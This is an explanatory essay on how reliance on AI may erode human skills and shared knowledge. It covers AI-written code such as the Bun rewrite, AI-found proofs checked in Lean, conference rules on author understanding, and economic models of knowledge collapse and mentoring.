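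Even so, "never-skilling" overstates what these experiments measured. Someone who learns less about Trio in an hour can still read the manual the next day. The more serious concern is that a generation of doctors or engineers could finish their training unable to do the job without AI, and no study has followed trainees long enough to see whether this happens. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which studied competitive programmers, comes closest. It found that newer programmers practise in a way that resembles working with AI, and that the change comes from new people arriving rather than established ones altering their habits. It cautions that these tests do not show that AI caused the difference.

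The distinction affects who can help in an emergency. Most professionals who have forgotten a skill were once competent, and a refresher may bring much of it back. But if newcomers never learn the skill, the people who can do the work get older every year. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on pilots' hand-flying might not hold if airlines taught less of it in future, because the pilots they studied had all learned to fly without the automation.

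### From a lower score to a lost service

None of these studies shows a society losing the ability to perform an essential function, and none was designed to. The experiments with AI lasted between a few minutes and a few months, while the invented radiology department took years to become dependent. The results could therefore be misleading in either direction, since small losses might accumulate with daily use, or people might learn to use AI in ways that keep their skills. A mathematical model of thresholds fitted to studies like these has to assume which of these happens.

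The tasks were also narrow, and losing skill at one part of a job matters most when the rest of the job depends on it. A doctor who misses some adenomas can still treat bleeding, and a programmer who knows little about Trio may know a lot about the rest of the system.

More importantly, nobody measured whether a service would fall below its minimum. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. About a quarter of endoscopists already miss the recommended rate, according to a large randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, yet their clinics stay open. An adenoma usually takes years to become cancer, so a health service would have time to notice the problem and retrain its doctors if it was measuring detection rates. An emergency department would not have that time, so a loss of skill that might be tolerable in endoscopy could be deadly there.

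The studies also didn't look at staffing cuts; all 19 Polish doctors were still at work. When the ten radiologists were reduced to four, the staffing cuts did more damage than lost skill.

A hospital could measure the combined effect of lost skill and lost staff by switching off its AI in one department for a planned week, with extra staff standing by to protect patients. It would count how many urgent cases the regular staff handled correctly and in time, recording newly qualified doctors' results separately. If the new doctors did much worse than the older ones, the hospital would have until the older ones retired to correct the problem.

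## Software and science that no person fully understands

A society can also come to depend on AI without anyone losing a skill. If an AI system writes a program or proof that no person has ever understood, people may be unable to repair or extend it without the AI, even if they are as good at programming or mathematics as ever.

How much this matters depends on what people can do with the work. They can *check* a result if they can establish that it is right. They *understand* it if they know why it is right, well enough to predict what would happen if part of it changed. They can *produce the next one* if they can do more work of the same kind without AI. For example, anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying. Someone who understands the result sees that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). That person can produce the next result by using the same method to factor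 8,091, which is 90² − 3², or 87 × 93, while someone who can only multiply has to try one number after another.

### Who writes the code

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, filed a description of its business with American regulators before selling shares to the public. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an amended version put Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September at over 90%. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour rereading each day's code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours at the same speed, so people at Anthropic cannot be reading all of it with the same care.

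Anthropic is probably not typical. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports the 75% figure for Google as of April. It also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, however, has reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that humans remain involved in AI research while AI automates parts of it. The human share may fall. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported in late November that the laboratory's chief, Koray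 Kavukcuoglu, regards AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent progress.

Anthropic's 90% and DeepMind's 88% are compatible, because the first measures who wrote the code and the second measures whether a person was involved in the change. Neither measures whether that person understood it. An engineer can steer an AI system without understanding its code, for example by telling it that a button doesn't work and asking it to try again.

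### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and people download it over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is partly an advertisement, but he is also unusually frank about what went wrong.

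The Zig version of Bun had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to rewrite it in Rust by hand. That might be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take over two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. Sumner rewrote Bun in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, for about $165,000.

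Nobody could have read all 1,009,272 added lines in that time. Reading one line per second without sleeping would have taken almost 12 days. Sumner read a good deal of the code beside the Zig original, but relied mainly on two kinds of check. Two other copies of Claude were told to look for faults in each piece of code, and saw the change but not the reasoning behind it. The whole program then had to pass Bun's existing tests, about 60,000 on Linux, which together make over a million comparisons between what Bun does and what it should do.

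People can run those tests without AI, but tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Nineteen known faults got through, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust. In Zig, the line always carried out the step inside it. The Rust command that Claude chose carries out the step only in the version developers use for testing, not in the version users receive, so the feature worked for the developers and sometimes broke for users. In another case, Claude put in a temporary number that cut how many file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Claude had marked the number as a stand-in in a code comment, but the number stayed until real projects hit the limit.

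Sumner argues that the team can maintain the new code because it copies the old structure so closely that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. This is mostly convincing, though the nearly identical line shows how a reader could understand the original perfectly and still misread the copy. The close copying also makes Bun a poor example of software that nobody understands. Sumner wrote the first version by hand over a year, and the team can apply its knowledge of that version to the new one. If Claude had written Bun from scratch, the team would have had no familiar version to compare it with. The resemblance will fade, because Sumner plans to gradually reshape the code into more typical Rust.

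Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from the rewrite that Bun could move to almost any language "in roughly a week or two". This is a real gain in flexibility, but it depends on continued access to AI. A team that moved to a language few of its members knew and then lost its AI would need a year or more to move back, by the old estimate.

### Repairing a program without its author

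Suppose AI has written a hospital's records system, and the system starts showing one patient's allergies on another patient's page. If the AI is unavailable, staff can still confirm the fault and check whether a repair has worked, but someone has to find the cause. Competent programmers can learn how the system works from its code, so the difficulty is mainly time. If the system has 500,000 lines and a programmer can master 1,000 a day (both invented figures), learning all of it would take 500 working days. Finding one fault takes far less, but the hospital needs correct allergy records soon. By the criterion used here, upkeep of the system depends on AI if the repair would take longer than the hospital can safely manage on paper.

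The time such repairs take has to be measured. In the experiment, programmers who learned with AI did worst on finding errors, which suggests that repairs could be slow, but it did not test professionals repairing a large program. A hospital could test its own team by planting a harmless fault in a copy of the system, turning off the AI and timing the repair.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that managers are likely to overestimate what such a team could do. Rohde calls the mechanism "capability masking", in which AI's plausible output makes it look as if an organisation has replaced its skilled people. The organisation then hires fewer of them, and the loss appears only when something unusual breaks. The paper gathers existing evidence and does not measure the effect itself. Its most interesting evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems,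 in which experienced developers working on their own large projects were 19% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

That slowdown is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. But the developers also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as which old behaviour they had to preserve because other programs depended on it. The developers had that knowledge themselves in 2025, but if AI writes the next such project without recording its reasons, perhaps nobody will have it.

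### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians have a much better check than programmers do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

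ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. If the hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are spread fairly evenly, and the number of primes up to *x* differs from a known formula by at most a fixed multiple of √*x* log *x*.

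Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof took 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from the axioms and from what came before. The kernel contains no AI, and experts can read it and write their own versions to compare with it.

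People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement and its main definitions are short, however long the proof is. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the day after its release. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could repeat the check without AI.

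The check does not explain why the hypothesis is true. At one minute per line and 40 hours a week, a person would need well over a century to read all 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version that followed on 25 November would take about 32 weeks at the same pace. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed this version, again by computer, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person could realistically try to understand the shorter version, but a reader can agree with every line and still not see why the method worked. Mathematicians need to know this to use the method on other problems without AI.

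No essential function depends on this proof. Mathematicians who lost AI would be no worse off than before they had it, like the remote clinic that had never had a radiologist, and they would still have a theorem they could trust. A records system that replaces one its staff understood is more worrying.

### Understanding at a whiteboard

People can come to understand a proof that AI has found. In 2026 OpenAI released such a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas studied the proof closely, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and working with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By early November Moshkovitz could explain the proof at a whiteboard in two hours, one for the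 background and one for the new construction.

So AI can help people understand what AI has produced. But this effort took some of the world's leading specialists, working on a famous problem they badly wanted to understand. Less famous results may never get such attention. Commenting on a different AI-found proof, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes AI research systems as "spitting out results which need to then be understood by humans".

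Most sciences also have nothing like Lean. A biologist who gets a promising hypothesis from AI may have to test it with an experiment, which can take months. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, surveyed over 600 scientists. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that AI's output needed substantial checking.

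### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test whether authors understand their own papers. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, published *Explaining the New Policies* to set out why its 99-member programme committee changed the rules for 2027. With AI, authors can now make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. The committee worried about a flood of mediocre papers and speakers who could not answer basic questions on their own results.

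Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Authors must also record a talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a 20-to-30-minute video in which a human author, visible on screen, explains the paper's main ideas and difficulties. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

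Despite the limit on submissions, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought it reasonable to expect. That is about 17 papers per committee member.

The video is a useful but fairly weak test of understanding. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and viewers can't interrupt a recording, as an interviewer could, to ask what happens if an assumption fails. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to test how well job candidates understand their own work. The committees would consider any works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, which should leave time for serious questions.

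Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences should require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. Such accounts would help show who produced a result, but an author could disclose everything and still understand very little. The STOC rules require understanding but allow AI throughout, so an excellent talk does not show that its author could produce another such paper without AI. Those rules are reasonable for a conference, but a government that wanted to know whether its researchers could work without AI would need a different test.

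| Work | Can people check it without AI? | Do people understand it? | Could people produce the next one without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Rust | Partly, by running tests | Largely, because it mirrors code they knew | Yes, but far more slowly |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, with Lean | The Lean check does not show this | Doubtful, since nobody had proved this one in 167 years |
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | Yes, by expert study | Yes, at least a few specialists | Unknown |
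| A STOC paper its authors cannot explain | Yes, if reviewers have the time and expertise | Not its authors | Not its authors |

### Nobody understood all of Linux either

Defenders of AI can point out that even before AI, programs and proofs, like Read's pencil, were often too complex for any one person to understand fully. The core of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, has tens of millions of lines of code, and no one knows them all. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians and filled well over 10,000 pages. The first proof of the four-colour theorem, in 1976, relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand.

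As with the pencil, though, people understood the separate parts of the first two examples, and others could ask them. The Linux project lists who is responsible for each part. The mathematicians who classified the groups declared the work complete in the early 1980s, although one part rested on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages, which they could write because they knew the field and what the missing part had to show. Lean's kernel would have rejected the unfinished proof at once, but it could not have shown anyone how to finish it.

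In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the people who write a program have a theory of it, meaning a grasp of how it matches the world and how it can sensibly change, and that they can never write all of this down. In one of his examples, a team took over a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The team had full documentation and advice from the original programmers, but still proposed changes that would have ruined the design. The original programmers spotted the problem immediately. Later programmers worked without the original programmers' guidance, and their additions eventually made the original design useless.

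Naur's argument implies that people were already losing their understanding of software before AI, because authors retire and teams break up. In April 2020, when unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's ageing computer systems, the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The state was running an important service on code that too few people could repair. Still, it could appeal to people who had once worked on such systems, whereas a program written by AI and studied by no one has no retired authors who could help.

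People can ask the AI instead, which remains available after staff leave and may explain a program more patiently than the colleague who wrote it. But unless someone has recorded why the program was written as it was, a new copy of the model has to work that out from the code, much as a human newcomer would. If the AI has been withdrawn, only a model kept in reserve could answer. Even a fairly weak one might help, because explaining code is often easier than writing it.

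## How sensible individual choices can run down shared knowledge

A programmer who works out why an old system behaves oddly solves a problem for one employer. If the programmer also writes the explanation down where others can find it, everyone who meets the same problem later is spared the work. The employer pays for the repair, but usually nobody pays for the explanation. Economists call a side effect on other people an *externality*. This one is beneficial, because people add to what everyone knows while solving their own problems.

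AI can remove the reason for that effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working out a difficult case takes a doctor 10 units of effort. It improves the patient's treatment by 12 units and adds 5 units to what other doctors know, perhaps through a published case report. The doctor goes ahead because 12 is more than 10. Then an AI system becomes available that can do most of the diagnosis, so the doctor's own effort would improve the treatment by only 7 units. That is less than 10, so the doctor stops. Yet the effort would still have produced 12 units of benefit, 7 to the patient and 5 to other doctors, which is more than the 10 it required.

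If every doctor makes the same sensible choice, the profession gradually learns less. Doctors who later had to manage without AI would have less knowledge to draw on, even if they had kept up their own skills.

### A stock that wears out

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process mathematically. It separates *general knowledge*, which is useful to a whole community, such as how a disease develops, from *context-specific knowledge*, which concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more to people who have more of the other. A doctor who records every symptom but misunderstands the disease may still choose the wrong treatment.

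In each period, a new group of people estimates two quantities, a general one that is the same for everybody and one specific to each person's case. An estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. People's effort gives them evidence about their own case and adds a little to the community's shared evidence. Each person's addition is too small to benefit them, so they consider only their own case when deciding how hard to work. AI gives everyone a free estimate about their own case, and the more accurate it is, the less people gain from their own effort.

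The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's shared estimate (formally, 1 divided by the variance of its error). It wears out because the world changes. New diseases appear, for example, and old treatments stop working. From one period to the next, the stock follows this rule:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + new input) + drift variance

The new input is what people's effort adds during the period, and the drift variance is the uncertainty that a changing world adds before the next period. Suppose the drift variance is 0.1 and X is 5. If people add 5 each period, the right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so X stays at 5. If AI leads people to cut their input to 1, the right-hand side becomes 1/6 + 0.1 ≈ 0.267, and X falls to 3.75.

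| | New input per period | Stock of general knowledge (X) | Chance of getting the general part right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 5 | 5.00 | 97% |
| One period later | 1 | 3.75 | 95% |
| Two periods later | 1 | 3.22 | 93% |
| Eventually | 1 | 2.70 | 90% |

With these numbers, an 80% cut in input lowers the chance of being right by only seven percentage points, partly because old knowledge stays useful for a while. But the table holds the input at 1. In the model, people who understand less in general also gain less from learning about their own case, so as X falls they make less effort, which lowers X further.

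### When the decline feeds itself

Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it brings them less. Acemoglu and colleagues set the burden of effort *e* at *e*^α/α, where α is greater than 1. If α is large, extra effort quickly becomes burdensome, so people's effort changes little when the reward changes, whereas with α close to 1, even small changes in the reward change effort a lot. The *elasticity* of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which it falls when the reward falls by 1%, is 1/(α − 1).

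A complete collapse of general knowledge is stable if α is below 1.25, which means an elasticity above 4. A community whose stock of general knowledge has fallen close to zero then keeps moving towards zero.

The figure of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to hold X steady with the effort people make as X shrinks. When X is already small and then halves, the effort needed falls to about a quarter. The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so it falls by about 29%. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort falls to half, which is still more than the quarter needed, and the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 5, their effort falls to about 18%, which is too little, and the stock shrinks again.

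When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, a community's stock of knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a certain threshold and falls to zero if it starts below. More accurate AI reduces effort at every level of knowledge, which raises the threshold and lowers the high level. At some accuracy the two meet. Beyond that point the high level disappears, and every community's knowledge eventually falls to zero, however much it had at the start. A small improvement in AI that crosses this point could therefore eventually cause a very large loss of knowledge.

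Better pooling of knowledge, by contrast, lowers the threshold and lets the community tolerate more accurate AI, because the same effort adds more to the stock when each person's discoveries reach more people. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of such pooling. In very large communities, though, the accuracy at which knowledge collapses grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so each tenfold increase in that number raises that accuracy by the same amount.

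If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap. A community with any general knowledge moves to a single positive level of it, and the Stone Center suggests that professions with mandatory training may be in this position. But better AI still lowers that level, which approaches zero as AI's advice approaches perfection. Whether the elasticity is above or below 4, the model implies that modestly accurate AI may leave people better off in the long run and that extremely accurate AI leaves them worse off.

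### Making the advice worse on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-phase policy. A regulator would first suppress AI's case-by-case recommendations completely, so that people had to rely on their own learning until the stock of knowledge recovered. It would then allow the recommendations but permanently cap their accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. It could enforce the cap by requiring random errors in the advice, which economists call "garbling". A community that still had plenty of general knowledge could skip the first phase, and it would not need the cap if its AI were already less accurate than that.

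The policy is optimal only by the standard Acemoglu and colleagues use, which is average welfare over an endless future. That standard gives no weight to what people lose during the suppression, such as when a patient gets a worse diagnosis. The policy can also come too late. If knowledge has fallen below the threshold that applies when there is no AI, even a complete ban will not bring it back.

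The cap would also leave little room for error. In very large communities, the best cap on AI accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. The trap exists only when α is below 1.25, so the best cap would be more than 80% of that collapse level. A regulator who set the cap 25% too high would allow the collapse it was meant to prevent, and nobody knows how to measure a real AI system's accuracy on the model's scale.

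In their critical appraisal of the model, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) also consider the cap politically infeasible, because no company wants to make its product worse and any country that required it would fall behind the others. They accept that rules for particular professions might work, since many professions already restrict how their members give advice.

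A tool can also keep people making an effort without telling them anything false. The guided tutor in the Turkish school experiment did this by giving hints instead of answers. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own reading of a scan before they saw the AI's. This would take more time, but it would not put deliberate mistakes into patients' diagnoses.

Kallel and El Louadi prefer better pooling, which a country can start without an international agreement. They want universities, professional bodies and open repositories to collect and check what people learn. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare at the high level of knowledge, which supports their proposal. The economist Thiemo Fetzer argues in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that markets alone will not provide enough of this. Companies can sell predictions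 about individuals, but they earn much less from checking claims, repeating experiments and reasoning in public, so Fetzer wants public and community institutions to reward that work.

A country might be tempted to let others fund general knowledge, since it crosses borders easily. Kallel and El Louadi warn that such a country could lose the ability to produce its own knowledge and to judge what it imports. It might not notice this loss until it needed people who could apply that knowledge without AI.

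### Advice that nobody can interpret

After a collapse in the model, the AI still estimates each person's own case as accurately as before, but people can't do anything useful with the estimate because they no longer have the general knowledge to go with it. This follows from the model's assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own.

Some advice is useful only to people who already have general knowledge of the subject. A precise measurement of a patient's potassium level is no help to someone who doesn't know what potassium does. But an AI system can also recommend a treatment, and the recommendation already contains the general knowledge. A nurse who knows little pharmacology can follow it and still give the right dose of the right drug. If AI supplies both the general knowledge and the details of each case, people may keep making good decisions long after they have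 lost the understanding behind them.

Dropping the assumption therefore makes the original model's collapse, in which AI can no longer help society, less likely. It doesn't remove the danger of structural dependence, because patients would do well only as long as the AI kept running.

Relaxing this assumption even slightly changes the end point. If knowing about their own case has some value by itself, people will make some effort to learn even when the community has no general knowledge, and that effort will add to the stock of general knowledge. The stock could still settle at a very low level, but it couldn't stay at zero.

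Kallel and El Louadi object to the division. They point out that new technologies create new kinds of skill, which the model doesn't include. Knowing when to distrust an AI's answer might be one. A model that counts only the old kinds of knowledge will overstate the loss, though it's unclear how much the new kinds would help people who had lost access to AI.

### Who else adds to the stock?

In the basic model, all new general knowledge comes from human effort. This assumption was already doubtful when the paper appeared in February 2026, and the AI-found proofs described earlier have made it harder to defend. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein shapes are now available to every biologist.

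Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this objection in an extension on "synthetic data", in which AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. Any such addition prevents the stock from falling to zero. In the earlier example, with a drift variance of 0.1, suppose people stopped contributing and AI added 0.1 per period. X would settle at about 0.95, and people would get the general part right about 67% of the time, which is much worse than 97% but not a collapse. If AI added 1 per period, X would settle at 2.70, exactly as it did when people added 1.

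The extension still concludes that more accurate advice reduces general knowledge, but it reaches this conclusion by holding AI's discoveries constant while its advice improves. In 2026, both improved together. If discoveries grow fast enough, general knowledge may rise even though people make less effort. In another extension, AI also helps people pool what they know, and the researchers prove their result only for cases where this help does not grow too quickly as AI becomes more accurate.

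They expect synthetic data to be most useful where a computer can check the answer, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. Mathematics was therefore one of the fields where AI was most likely to add knowledge, and AI's success there is weaker evidence of what it can do in medicine, where testing an idea can take years.

People can also add steadily to the stock of shared knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the scholar Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model learns only to solve their own problems, while real societies have people whose main role is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. Robbins draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues into why women live so long after their childbearing years. In every population they studied, about a third of adult women were past childbearing age and still productive, and their experience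 helped younger relatives survive. People who preserve knowledge do not work for the reward that AI takes away, so they would go on contributing when others stopped. In the model, their contribution, like synthetic data, would keep the stock from falling to zero.

Robbins is right about the mathematics, and the missing people include teachers, textbook editors and the volunteers who maintain open software. But a stock of knowledge above zero may still be far too small, as the example with an input of 0.1 shows. An employer can also stop paying for the role, or lose the person who fills it, as the accounting firm did.

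Today's senior experts learned their work before AI could do it. Robbins suggests creating posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for people with decades of experience, who would check AI's output and use its failures to improve standards. This is a good use of today's experts, but in 30 years the posts will have to be filled by people who are starting their careers now, and they may never have learned to do the work without AI.

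### Fewer places beside the best experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how those beginners learn *tacit* knowledge, the practical judgement that people can't fully write down and have to pick up by working beside someone who has it. A junior banker, for example, can learn from a manual how to fill in a financial model, but learns which model to trust by watching a senior colleague choose.

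People in Ide's model live for two periods, first as novices who do routine tasks for an expert, and then as experts exactly as skilled as their mentor. Each expert needs more than one novice, so the best experts pass their skill to several novices and the weakest find none. The average skill of those who produce therefore rises with each generation, and the economy grows.

Now a machine takes over some of the routine tasks and does them better, so output rises at once. The best experts need fewer novices, and the novices they turn away go to weaker experts, some of whom could not previously afford to hire anyone. No novice loses a job, but many learn from worse mentors and later mentor others less well.

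In Ide's illustrative example, each expert employs 1.7 novices on average until further automation cuts this to 1.2. The machines are twice as productive as the novices they replace. The discount rate suggests that a period lasts about ten years. Ide's formulas then give these results, with output at the time of the change set to 1 for an economy that does not automate further:

| Periods since the change | Output without further automation | Output with further automation |
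|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 2.42 |

The economy that automated is richer for about 30 years and poorer after that. This shows why a government that looked only at the first decade or two might consider the change a clear success, although the numbers are not a forecast.

The best firms have too little reason to keep novices. Training with a brilliant expert may be worth a great deal of money to a beginner over a lifetime, but beginners have no money, and banks won't lend against know-how that they can't inspect or repossess, so the most beginners can offer is to work for free. The firm therefore ignores part of the training's value and automates the job, even when the later loss is greater than the saving.

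A more common fear is never-skilling across a whole economy, where firms save money now and never train the next generation. In Ide's model, this happens only in the extreme case. If automation in the example went so far that each expert needed only 0.9 novices, one novice in ten would find no mentor and learn nothing, and long-run growth would stop.

AI could also have the opposite effect. If it saves the best experts enough time, they can run more projects and take on more novices in total, even if each project needs fewer. It might also create new tasks for beginners, or teach them some of the judgement they would have learned from a mentor. Ide shows that growth rises when such changes bring more novices to the best experts. The result also depends on a few experts always being far better than the rest, because growth in the basic model comes entirely from spreading their skill.

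The evidence so far suggests that AI is replacing some junior workers. Ide cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that did not, while senior employment held steady. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a relative fall of 16% in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. But one study found gains for younger workers, and another, in Denmark, found little effect on earnings. None of this research tracks which mentors the displaced beginners ended up with, so it cannot test Ide's main claim.

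There is better evidence that mentors matter. In a study of a large American company by Emanuel and colleagues (2026), young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. This finding makes Ide's mechanism plausible and suggests that governments should ask who is training beginners, as well as how many beginners have jobs.

### Questions people no longer ask in public

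The clearest sign that people are contributing less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions and anyone can read the answers. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that people posted 1,442 new questions there in July 2026, down more than 99% from about 207,000 in March 2014.

*Stack overflow is almost dead*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the start of Stack Overflow's decline to around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, so AI did not cause all of it. The best evidence that AI made the decline worse is a study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), described by Kallel and El Louadi. It found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar websites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

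An unasked question is a loss to shared knowledge only if the answer would have taught people something new, and many answers would not have. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) compared questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release with those from the three years after. The fall in easy questions was almost entirely in topics that Stack Overflow already covered thoroughly, and difficult questions rose. A chatbot does little harm by answering a routine question, such as how to sort a list, that has already been answered many times. But the study's data end in 2025, and a website with only 1,442 questions a month can't have many difficult ones.

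The loss of users may matter more than the loss of their questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced ones remained active. The remaining discussion is more expert for now, but fewer beginners are asking experts for help in public, and some of those who left might later have answered questions themselves.

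Programmers may also be reasoning as much as ever, but in private chats and company documents. Kallel and El Louadi stress that a count of public questions can't show whether knowledge has disappeared or moved. Even if it has only moved, programmers at other companies can't read the private chats that now hold it. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, also cautions that the count covers one platform, not all programming work.

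The evidence on Wikipedia is much weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six language editions from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it was not. It found no significant fall in reading or editing, although growth may have been slower where people could use ChatGPT. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with those that did not. The similar articles lost readers relative to the others, but the evidence that they also received fewer edits was inconclusive.

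Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless cite that study as a sign that people are writing less as well as reading less. The claim about writing is stronger than the study supports, even though Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote the study. Their model depends on people contributing, and an article does not get worse because fewer people read it. Fewer readers may eventually mean fewer editors, but AI could also bring in new ones. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) mentions research suggesting that chatbots make it easier for newcomers to start editing while raising the standard others expect of them.

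### How strongly do people respond?

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, shared knowledge can collapse even if everyone chooses sensibly, so good individual decisions do not guarantee a good collective result. They call their analysis "purely theoretical" and do not estimate how likely those conditions are.

In other models too, easily obtained answers can leave a society worse off. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reviews one by Baumann and colleagues (2026), in which people choose between making an effort and using an AI model that becomes less useful as more people rely on it. Welfare can fall below what it was before AI. The same review describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues (2026) in which people can copy an AI or learn for themselves, and easy copying brings no lasting benefit unless people go back to learning for themselves when a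 copied answer fails. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether people notice AI's mistakes, and mistakes become harder to notice as they become rarer.

The trap that Acemoglu and colleagues describe depends crucially on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. A value above 4 seems high, since economists' estimates of how much working hours respond to pay are mostly below 1, although hours are a poor guide to how hard people think. The elasticity probably also varies between occupations. Doctors have to train for years, can lose their licences and may face lawsuits, so they have much more reason than hobbyist programmers to keep learning even when AI gives excellent advice.

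In another extension of the model, the trap begins at an elasticity below 4 if people's public contributions fall faster than their effort. For example, if halving effort cuts contributions to a quarter, perhaps because people still solve their own problems but stop writing about them, the trap begins at 2. If contributions fall more slowly than effort, it begins above 4.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the response by studying organisations that introduce AI at different times. Researchers would count public contributions before and after, and record separately whether people contributed less or stopped altogether. This would show which professions are adding less to common knowledge, but it would not measure the model's elasticity directly, because it would mix changes in how hard people work with changes in how much they share.

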